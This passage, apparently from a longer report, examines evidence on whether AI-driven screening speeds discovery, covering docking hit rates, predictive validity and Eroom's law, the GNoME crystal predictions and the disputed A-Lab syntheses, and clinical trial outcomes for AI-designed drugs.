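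| Protein | Library | Molecules tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC | 99 million | 44 | 11% |
| AmpC | 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 22% |
| AmpC | 13.2 billion | 241 | 44% |
| CB2 | 7 million | 34 | about 17% |
| CB2 | 2.6 billion | 290 | 17% |

The AmpC rates all count molecules with a K<sub>i</sub> up to 400 micromolar, a much looser standard than the 15 micromolar for CB2. According to the blog post *Virtual screening. Validated*, 1,296 of the 1,521 molecules behaved properly in the test and had scores in the top 1 percent.

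The hit rate against AmpC doubled from the smallest library to the next, but the first rate comes from only five hits in 44 tests. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 24 percent, so the true rate could have been as high as in the larger library. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only in samples of several hundred. Most docking studies test far fewer molecules, so their hit rates are too uncertain to show a modest benefit from a bigger library.

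The top 44 molecules from the larger screen provide stronger evidence. Of these, 47.7 percent were hits, compared with 11.4 percent of the 44 from the smaller library, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the selection methods also differed, because the larger screen included both molecules that the software chose by score alone and molecules that people picked.

The larger screen also found more than 50 times as many inhibitors, molecules that block the enzyme. Most of that gain came from testing about 29 times as many molecules in the laboratory, since the hit rate only doubled. If researchers had tested only 44 molecules from the larger library, a 22 percent hit rate would have given them about 10 inhibitors, compared with five from the smaller library.

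The jump from 22 to 44 percent in the third AmpC screen partly reflects stricter selection. Its 241 molecules came from about the top one in 250,000 of the library, while the earlier screen's 1,296 came from the top one in 100. For a fairer comparison, Mailhot and colleagues took 187 molecules from their screen and the 187 best-scoring molecules tested from the earlier one. The larger library produced 27 inhibitors with a K<sub>i</sub> below 13 micromolar, and the smaller one produced 11. The strongest inhibitor in the larger library's set had a K<sub>i</sub> of 0.22 micromolar, compared with 0.86 for the strongest in the smaller library's set. But the earlier screen had found an inhibitor at 0.46 micromolar that fell outside the comparison because it ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested, so a docking score remains a poor guide to which hit is strongest.

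For CB2, the larger library didn't raise the hit rate, but its best molecules bound much more tightly, one of them more than 14 times as tightly as anything from the smaller library. Some of that difference is expected from testing 290 molecules instead of 34, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exceptional one. The two screens found molecules with a K<sub>i</sub> of 1 micromolar or less at about the same rate, 10 out of 290 and at least one out of 34. The screens also used different structures of the receptor, one in its active state and the other in its inactive state.

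A third CB2 screen, of 1.6 billion molecules, used the same active structure as the small screen but, to save time, tried only a quarter as many arrangements of each molecule. At least 16 of the 151 molecules tested (11 percent) were hits. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not fully test every promising molecule. Still, the less thorough docking may have offset some of the benefit of screening over 200 times as many candidates.

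A small library can also be a good enough starting point. Rachman and colleagues took a modest hit from the library of 7 million and tested its close relatives. The eight best bound 10 to 140 times as tightly as the original. However, some of the relatives came from the billion-molecule catalogue, so large libraries are also useful for improving a hit from a small one.

The evidence favours bigger libraries for AmpC and is mixed for CB2. All the experiments come from the laboratory of Brian Shoichet and John Irwin at the University of California, San Francisco, and both men have co-founded companies that do docking or drug discovery. The laboratory has studied AmpC for years, and the enzyme's strongest inhibitors mostly share one chemical group. Mailhot and colleagues expect large screens to have difficulty with proteins whose binding sites are more open.

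### Predictive validity and Eroom's law

A hit has only been shown to bind to a protein. To become a drug, it must also reach the right tissue, affect the disease and be safe enough, and most candidates that reach patients still fail. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) studied how a whole series of drug-development tests performs. They define predictive validity as how closely an early test's ranking of candidates matches that of a later, more definitive test, and measure it as a correlation, like *r* above.

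In Scannell and Bosley's model, researchers advance every candidate whose test score exceeds one threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its true value exceeds another. If the test threshold is 2.32 standard deviations above average, researchers have to screen about 100 candidates for each one they advance, and at 3.09 they have to screen about 1,000. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the advanced candidates would succeed when one in 100 candidates is good enough, and when only one in 100,000 is.

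Across much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased that share more than screening ten times as many candidates did, and in some cases it did as much as screening a hundred times as many. The simpler formula for the top scorer gives similar results. In a screen of a thousand candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening about 12 times as many. In a screen of a million, it helps as much as screening about 200 times as many. Scannell and Bosley point out that most people in drug research would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice, but would be very impressed by a tenfold increase in speed.

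Adding candidates helps little when the test is poor. If the correlation between test scores and true values is 0.1, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the top scorer's expected true value by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.46 if the correlation is 0.9.

Even much more accurate docking would have limited value, because whether a drug helps patients depends on more than how strongly it binds to its target. Suppose docking scores have a correlation of 0.5 with binding strength, binding strength has a correlation of 0.3 with benefit to patients, and the scores are related to benefit only through binding. The correlation between docking scores and benefit is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Docking that predicted binding strength perfectly would raise it only to 0.3.

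Scannell and Bosley developed the model to explain why drug research became less productive even though its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold decline. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips. Meanwhile, the number of drug-like molecules that a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

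Jack Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the decline stopped around 2010, but that output per dollar has stayed roughly flat since then. He still thinks the four causes that he and his colleagues proposed in 2012 are broadly right:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of cheap, effective old ones.
- Regulators, reflecting public opinion, have become less willing to accept risk.
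- Companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in people.

*Managing risks in drug discovery* (Kannt and Wieland, 2016) also mentions the rising standard of existing treatments, and adds poor risk management and published findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce.

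Another common explanation is that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this seldom define the fruit, and often judge how high it hangs by the rising cost of research, which makes the argument circular. In their more specific version, the fruit is good disease models, meaning the animals, cells or other systems that stand in for patients. A model that predicts well leads to good drugs, and once a disease has good drugs, companies have less reason to work on it and move on to diseases with worse models.

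Stomach-acid drugs show how useful a good animal model can be. Scannell recalls that in the early 1970s, researchers measured acid production, side effects and each drug's path through the body simultaneously in live animals. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but was highly informative.

The hypothesis about disease models is plausible but hard to test, because researchers seldom know how well a model predicts until drugs have succeeded or failed in patients. Scannell and Bosley show that a small decline in predictive validity could have cancelled out huge gains in speed, but not that such a decline happened. The other causes could also explain much of the trend without any change in early testing, since a drug that must beat a good existing treatment needs a larger and more expensive trial.

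### Do newer AI models predict better?

Docking's predictions of binding could be much better. Newer AI systems called co-folding models predict the structure of a protein and a molecule together, so the predicted protein can change shape around the molecule. *Boltz-2* describes a model of the same name that also predicts how strongly the two will bind.

*Rise of AI Technologies in Virtual Screening* (Cecchini and Sinenka, April 2026) tested Boltz-2 on the top-scoring molecules from ten very large docking screens for which laboratory results existed. Boltz-2 was twice as successful as any other rescoring method. The test was demanding because every molecule had already scored well in docking.

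*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage. It used 551 molecules that bind to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, whose structures were still unpublished when the models' training data ended. For the 202 molecules with fully measured potency, Boltz-2's predictions agreed best with the measurements, and docking scores agreed only weakly. On hit lists for AmpC and two receptors, Boltz-2 and docking scores separated real binders from false ones better than AlphaFold 3's confidence score did. The paper describes the correlations as modest but independent and recommends combining the methods.

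Combining two scores helps only if their errors differ. Suppose docking has a correlation of 0.3 with true binding strength and an AI model has one of 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two has a correlation of about 0.55. In a screen of a million molecules, that improves the results as much as giving the AI model 12 times as many candidates. But if the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, adding docking brings no improvement. Scannell and Bosley found that requiring candidates to pass a second test as well can even reduce the share of accepted candidates that succeed, if the second test predicts the outcome poorly and mostly repeats the first.

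The AI models' accuracy on unfamiliar proteins is less clear. Researchers had earlier altered proteins to fill their binding pockets, but co-folding models still placed molecules inside them with high confidence, which suggests that the models had memorised patterns from their training data. More encouragingly, Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 placed unfamiliar molecules about as accurately as familiar ones. However, Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength did not correlate with whether it had placed the molecule correctly.

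*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that predicts binding from the molecules alone, using four proteins from real drug projects. The models agreed well for only one protein, whose test molecules resembled ones in the public database of protein structures. For two others, they did not agree at all. At least one model must have ranked the molecules for those proteins badly, but the comparison doesn't show which.

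*Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) describes retraining only the parts of Boltz-2 that predict binding, using a small number of measured compounds for each protein. This moved more of the true binders to the top of the ranking. A laboratory could therefore use its first round of tests to improve the ranking for its second, which may be better than using them all on the original top scorers.

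Co-folding is far slower than docking, so researchers cannot yet run it on a whole library of billions. *Boltzina* (2025) gives Boltz-2 the positions found by a docking program instead of having it predict them. This made Boltz-2 about seven times as fast and somewhat less accurate, though still much more accurate than docking alone. Screening more than a billion molecules remained a challenge. For now, the practical approach is to dock the library, rescore the best molecules with an AI model and send a few hundred to the laboratory.

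All of these studies measure how well AI predicts binding, but Scannell is concerned with the later steps. He warns that if the cells or animals that supply the data are poor stand-ins for patients, AI will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that first develop tests closely related to human disease and then use AI to run them on more candidates.

### When more candidates help

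A journal or patent office must give every applicant a decision, but a chemist can leave a billion molecules untested without giving a reason, so a larger library doesn't create a backlog in the laboratory. It can still waste the laboratory's time if artefacts fill the list of molecules to test. At Lyu and colleagues' example rate of one in 100,000, a library of 10 million molecules contains 100 artefacts, which could fill the whole list if the laboratory tests only the top 100. With a filter that caught 99 percent of artefacts, the library would have to reach a billion molecules before 100 got through.

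Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Mailhot and colleagues' method docks a sample of the library, looks for molecules similar to the best ones, docks those, and repeats. In their AmpC screen, it found about 92 percent of the top-scoring molecules while prioritising only 0.5 percent of the library. They estimate that screening a trillion molecules this way would take less than a month on 5,000 processors.

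Laboratories cannot test candidates as fast as computers find them. About 50,000 molecules in the library of 13.2 billion scored well enough to test, and the researchers tested 241. If the 44 percent hit rate held for the rest of the 50,000, the library would contain about 22,000 AmpC inhibitors, far more than anyone could develop.

A surplus of candidates is useful when a drug has to meet several unrelated requirements, such as binding strongly, dissolving well, reaching the right tissue and leaving other proteins alone. If one molecule in ten meets each of four independent requirements, only one in 10,000 meets them all. A thousand candidates would probably include none, while a million would include about 100. But researchers can identify those 100 only if they have a reasonably accurate test for each requirement.

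The later tests are also more expensive. A company with a longer list of candidates can choose more strictly, sending the same number of molecules, but better ones, to animal studies and clinical trials. If it keeps the old standard and sends more molecules instead, the backlog moves to these expensive tests. Scannell expects some of this to happen as AI makes early research cheaper, with delays building up at the steps that are still slow.

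## Predicted crystals and the robot laboratory

If a computer generates candidates faster than a laboratory can test them, one option is to automate the laboratory too. Materials scientists tried this in 2023. On 29 November, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The same day, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from the A-Lab, a robot laboratory that, by the team's count, had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

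Researchers had long wanted to make materials faster. Gregoire (2019), in *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery*, called synthesis a primary bottleneck because computers were already predicting new energy materials so quickly. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, says that a chemist working by hand sometimes succeeds in two weeks and sometimes works for six months and gets no result.

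### What GNoME predicted

GNoME searches for inorganic crystals, which manufacturers use in batteries, computer chips and solar panels. According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced it, experiments had produced about 20,000 crystals calculated to be stable, and earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000.

GNoME generated many of its candidates by altering known crystals, for example by swapping some atoms for similar ones, as *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* explains. A neural network estimated how stable each candidate was and discarded the unpromising ones. The researchers then checked the rest with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, and used the results to improve the network.

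"Stable" here means that the atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB whose energy is 1.0 electronvolt per atom below that of the separate elements, and someone then predicts a compound A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, and their energy would average 0.5 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements. A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is more than 0.5 below. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull.

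Each new stable compound can make others unstable. Suppose a compound A₂B has an energy 0.70 below the elements. It is stable if the alternative is a mixture of A and AB, which reaches only 0.67. But if A₃B turns out to be at 0.60, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches 0.73, and A₂B is no longer stable. Slides by Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, show that all 2.2 million predictions were stable compared with the compounds in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. When the researchers compared the predictions with each other, most turned out to be unstable, leaving about 380,000.

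Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable crystals by the time the paper appeared, so the method can find real compounds. Nobody had tried to make most of the rest, and the figure leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate. The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show which ingredients would produce it in a furnace.

### How the A-Lab worked

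In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took the A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. They kept predicted compounds on or very near the convex hull and excluded those containing rare, toxic or radioactive elements. They also removed compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to obtain, so the targets were more practical than a random selection from GNoME's list would have been.

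For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients based on similar compounds, and a second model set the temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the slurry and heated it for four hours in one of four furnaces. They then ground the cooled product and scanned it for eight minutes in an X-ray diffraction machine.

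The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that can help identify the crystal. A neural network compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns for known crystals containing the same elements, and with one calculated from the target's predicted structure. Another program then used Rietveld refinement, adjusting details of a proposed structure, such as the spacing of its atoms, until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

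The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, an algorithm identified which ingredients had reacted with each other and searched for a better route. For one calcium iron phosphate, the new route avoided two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in about 17 days, or about 21 a day, and the team reported success with 41 of the 58 targets. At a pace of 58 targets every 17 days, one such laboratory would take about 300 years to work through GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, but a hundred would take about three.

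Some of the failures came from errors in the predictions. The A-Lab could not make an ytterbium molybdenum oxide that was probably never stable. It had looked stable because the database understated the stability of a competing oxide. A search for stable crystals is more likely to select compounds with errors of this kind, another case of the winner's curse. Targets with more favourable calculated energies were not clearly more likely to be made, although all the targets were close to the hull.

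### What the robots had made

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts about the identifications soon after publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products, including two made with human help. They concluded that the A-Lab had made three of the predicted compounds and that other researchers had already reported all three.

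The most common problem was disorder. If potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, the two metals usually scatter at random over the same positions in the crystal. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions in a repeating pattern. DFT needs a definite atom in every position, so databases like the Materials Project contain only ordered structures. A predicted crystal can therefore look new even though chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

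Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version was known | 24 |
| Very poor match with the measured pattern | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already in the main crystal database | 3 |

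Five of the products were lead antimony oxides, each with a third metal. Chemists had described disordered versions in the 1980s, and all five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used variants of. For another product, a magnesium nickel oxide, the predicted order should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms also matched what chemists would expect from a random mix of magnesium and nickel in the recipe's proportions.

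Sometimes the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have distinguished a predicted crystal from a known disordered one. The pattern of one predicted copper compound differs from that of its known disordered version mainly by a peak at 9.3 degrees, and the scans started at 10. Two metals with nearly the same number of electrons also reflect X-rays almost equally, so their ordered and disordered crystals can have practically the same pattern. If a chemist thinks there is an 80 percent chance that two such metals are mixed at random, even a perfect match with the ordered structure leaves that chance at 80 percent, because the disordered one would match just as well. Unlike a proof checker, which can accept a proof without considering other theorems, a chemist has to compare a new crystal with every known compound that might plausibly have formed instead.

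Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab's analysis was aimed too much at confirming the target and too little at finding other explanations. For a potassium titanium chromium phosphate, the published match left several peaks unexplained. They all belonged to chromium oxide, a common impurity, and a known phosphate without chromium accounted for the rest of the pattern.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which made the data less precise, and they did not present their own matches as definitive. For many samples, they showed only that the evidence was inadequate, not that the predicted compound was absent.

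### The correction

In December 2023, Ceder posted more data that he said confirmed the A-Lab's results (Chemistry World, 2024). He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team published an *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials". The team also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. It reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, while four remained inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the reanalysis.

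| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | Targets made, described as novel | 41 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Targets made as predicted | 3 of 58 |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | Targets made in ordered or partly disordered form | 36 of 57 |

The counts of 3 and 36 differ partly because they use different definitions of success. If a sample has the right metals in the right proportions but in random positions, the corrected paper counts it as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure. The looser definition is a fair test of whether the robots can make a given composition, but a poor test of the prediction, because the energy was calculated for the ordered crystal.

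Some of the disagreement is about what the samples contain. The corrected paper states that none of the 36 patterns can be matched satisfactorily without the target, but Leeman and colleagues matched several with other known compounds. The critics were largely right about novelty, and the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

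The robots made the samples in 17 days. The original paper passed peer review at *Nature*, but the journal's record of what the robots had made took almost 26 months to correct.

### Disorder in GNoME's list

The same weakness affects GNoME's predictions. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found little evidence of compounds that were at once credible, new and useful. One prediction puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, but their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix. DFT calculations at absolute zero give an ordered structure because they leave out entropy, which favours random arrangements at furnace temperatures.

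When a prediction gives separate positions to atoms that actually mix across the same positions, the predicted crystal is less symmetrical than the real one. The problem therefore shows up in statistics for the whole list. Two types of symmetry account for about 16 percent of known inorganic crystals but just over 2 percent of GNoME's 384,870 stable structures.

About 11 percent of the structures contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Actinium is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram, and its compounds have no industrial use. Cheetham and Seshadri also object to calling the predictions "materials," because chemists usually reserve the word for compounds with some demonstrated use.

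To test novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the stable structures at random and found a known crystal with a closely related structure for each. If fewer than 74 percent of the whole list had such a match, all ten would match less than 5 percent of the time. But some of the matches depended on replacing one element with a similar one, and a new composition in a familiar structure can still be a new compound. Cheetham and Seshadri consider the compositions credible and the underlying approach sound.

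DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that critics have since called for a retraction. Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database and think more than 10 percent of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing crystals. The exact duplicates would affect less than 1 percent of the stable list. The near duplicates matter more, though whether a crystal with one or two replaced atoms is new depends on how much its properties change.

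Estimates of how many of the structures would be disordered in reality vary widely. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found a known disordered parent for only 0.73 percent of a sample of GNoME's stable structures. It treats this as a minimum, because experimental databases are incomplete, and cites predictions that most are prone to disorder. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives a rough indication of why. It examined 55,619 four-element GNoME compounds that a model predicted could be made. About 70 percent contained at least three metals, two of them similar enough in size that they might swap places.

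### Predicted and made by 2026

The number of predictions has kept growing. By September 2025, generative models had helped researchers design tens of millions of new materials, according to the MIT AI Hardware Program (2025). The review *From prediction to realization* reports millions of AI-predicted stable crystals, of which several hundred have been made.

Careful work on predicted crystals is still slow. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication, describes a team that narrowed AI predictions to six finalists after removing compounds with rare or toxic elements. The team reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, and expects to be faster next time.

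Other researchers can use predictions before such confirmation. Berkeley Lab announced the addition of GNoME's 380,000 stable structures to the Materials Project on the day the GNoME paper appeared. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) describes a collection of 14.6 million structures that an AI agent expands automatically. The collection's software identifies duplicates by a structural fingerprint but doesn't apply this test to disordered crystals. A predicted ordered crystal and its known disordered version could therefore have separate entries.

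Better tools for spotting disorder are appearing. *SWORD* (2026) presents a method for labelling ordered and disordered crystals so that software can find duplicates and judge whether a predicted structure is new. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes models trained on experimental crystals to identify which predicted structures are likely to be disordered. Laboratories could use these tools to screen predictions before using furnace time on a compound that chemists already know.

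Predicting the disordered structure itself is harder. *EP-Flow* (2026) reports that two existing methods, adapted to the task, found a matching structure for only 15 and 10 percent of the smaller crystals in one test.

### From making to identifying

These tools mostly help before the experiment, and it is still unclear whether newer robot laboratories identify their products more reliably than the A-Lab did. Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems better suited to molecular compounds than to inorganic solids. The crystals of a molecular compound change completely when its composition changes, but an inorganic solid can take up a few different atoms and keep almost the same X-ray pattern, even though its properties change a great deal. She thinks a knowledgeable person has to analyse the data until software can allow for this.

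That limits how much robots can speed up the whole process. The A-Lab reported about 2.4 successes a day, which a specialist might be able to check. A hundred such laboratories would report about 240 a day. The A-Lab also stops working on a target once its software reports success, so a mistaken identification would end those experiments too early.

Some improvements would be fairly simple. Software could try to explain each pattern with known compounds before considering the target, and report a result as inconclusive when both fit. Laboratories could also measure the chemical composition of their products, which many chemical societies already require for new compounds. Leeman and colleagues point out that such measurements give only an average for a mixture, so the robots would have to make purer products. The A-Lab's 50 percent threshold is far below what chemists normally expect.

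A blind test would show how much progress the software has made. Chemists could prepare ordered and disordered versions of the same compounds, along with mixtures of known compounds, and send the unlabeled samples to several robot laboratories. The most informative figure would be how often each laboratory reported a new material when the sample contained none.

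## Clinical trials of AI-designed drugs

A robot laboratory can repeat a failed synthesis the next day, but a clinical trial takes longer because volunteers have to agree to take an unproven drug, doctors have to enrol and monitor them, and the drug needs time to change the course of a disease. AI has so far sped up the search for candidate drugs far more than the trials. If it produces more candidates than trials can handle, the backlog should build up among drugs that have left the laboratory and are waiting to be tested in patients.

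### The three phases

In Phase 1, researchers give a drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to see whether people tolerate it and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough patients to support approval.

The table shows the FDA's usual ranges for participants and average costs from Santoro (2026). Historical pass rates vary by source. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives 40 to 65 percent for Phase 1 and about 40 percent for Phase 2, but Wu (2026), in *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？*, cites 25.6 percent for new molecules in Phase 2. The Phase 3 rate comes from Teslo (2026), *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

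| Phase | Participants | Average cost | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | $4 million | 40–65% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | $13 million | 26–40% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | $20 million, often far more | About 58% |

Phase 1 trials need few people, but preparing for them is slow. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that these trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Companies that fear a refusal send the agency more data than it needs. Ethics review, hospital contracts and recruitment follow.

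Phase 2 trials are limited by how many patients have the right disease at the right stage and are willing to join. Phase 3 trials need many more of these patients. An investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes negotiating with hundreds or thousands of sites around the world, then enrolling and monitoring patients at each. A trial that counts deaths or fractures also has to run until enough of them have happened.

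In the US, a company may start testing a drug in humans 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An overloaded FDA would therefore delay finished drugs but let some first studies in humans begin after a hurried review. This would put few people at risk, since Phase 1 trials are small and the FDA can stop a study later, but those people would take the drug when doctors know least about it.

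### A first count of successes

An early study, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), found success rates of 80 to 90 percent in Phase 1 and about 40 percent in Phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind those rates. More than 100 companies built around AI had put 75 compounds into trials since 2015. Of the 24 with a Phase 1 result, 21 had succeeded, and of the ten with a Phase 2 result, four had.

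With so few drugs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Phase 1 success rate is wide, from about 68 to 97 percent. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the historical rate, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. The Phase 2 interval, based on four successes out of ten, is 12 to 74 percent, so AI-designed drugs could be much worse than ordinary ones in that phase, about the same or much better.

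The Phase 1 result may reflect which drugs these companies chose more than how well AI designs them. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most of the programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The 75 compounds also include existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and a drug that people have already taken safely should do well in Phase 1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* adds that the compounds were not a random sample. A fairer test would compare each one with a drug developed without AI and aimed at the same target in the same year.

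Santoro reports the study's estimate that an AI-designed drug's chance of reaching the market roughly doubles, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, assuming Phase 3 success stays at its historical rate. All of that gain comes from the cheapest phase, so the Phase 1 advantage, if real, is still worth less than it sounds.

If drugs pass the three phases at rates of 50, 40 and 58 percent, companies have to run an average of 8.6 Phase 1, 4.3 Phase 2 and 1.7 Phase 3 trials for each drug that succeeds. At Santoro's average trial costs, that would come to about $125 million. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 87.5 percent would save about $15 million, while raising the Phase 2 rate by the same proportion, to 70 percent, would save about $39 million.

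### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the failures

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed to treat a disease that scars the lungs. AI chose the protein the drug targets and designed the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

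This result is promising because patients with this disease normally get worse. But the trial lasted only 12 weeks and split its 71 patients into four groups, so each average comes from fewer than 20 people and the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlap. According to Wu, Insilico announced the start of a Phase 3 trial on 8 July 2026.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Its Phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). One trial compared it directly with deucravacitinib, an older pill that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) by Stein Gold, who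 led the trial. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision.

Whether zasocitinib would be the first AI-discovered drug to be approved depends on the definition. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs mainly use physics to calculate how tightly a molecule binds, with machine learning in support. Its target protein was already known. If AI must have found both the target and the molecule, zasocitinib doesn't qualify and the first could be rentosertib. Counting every drug that software helped to design would include a large share of modern drugs.

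The definition of an AI-designed drug also affects the success rate. Enthusiasts can count zasocitinib as an AI success and attribute a failed drug from the same kind of software to ordinary chemistry, while sceptics can do the reverse. Schrödinger stopped developing one such failed drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs.

Most of the other prominent failures were drugs that did not seem to work:

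- Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of helping, as Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports. Recursion dropped it in 2025.
- Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.
- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*.

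These cases fit the pattern of safe molecules that don't help patients, but a list of famous failures can't give a failure rate.

A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One of its authors, writing in the Timmerman Report, adapts the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers to ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics. Delay is surely part of the answer. A drug with Phase 2 results today was probably designed four or more years ago, when the tools were much weaker, so trial results so far are little evidence of what current models can do. According to Primack and Rychlewski, the paper's authors respond to this defence that AI's supporters had promised to shorten those timelines.

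### Has a surge arrived?

Wu reports that regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by July 2026, and few have entered trials. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 compounds that entered trials over about nine years, or about eight a year. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year, and Teslo estimates that a drug entering trials has about a one in ten chance of success, so maintaining that approval rate takes about 500 new entrants a year. Eight is less than 2 percent of that number. The count excludes large drug companies that use AI themselves, and recent years were probably busier than the average.

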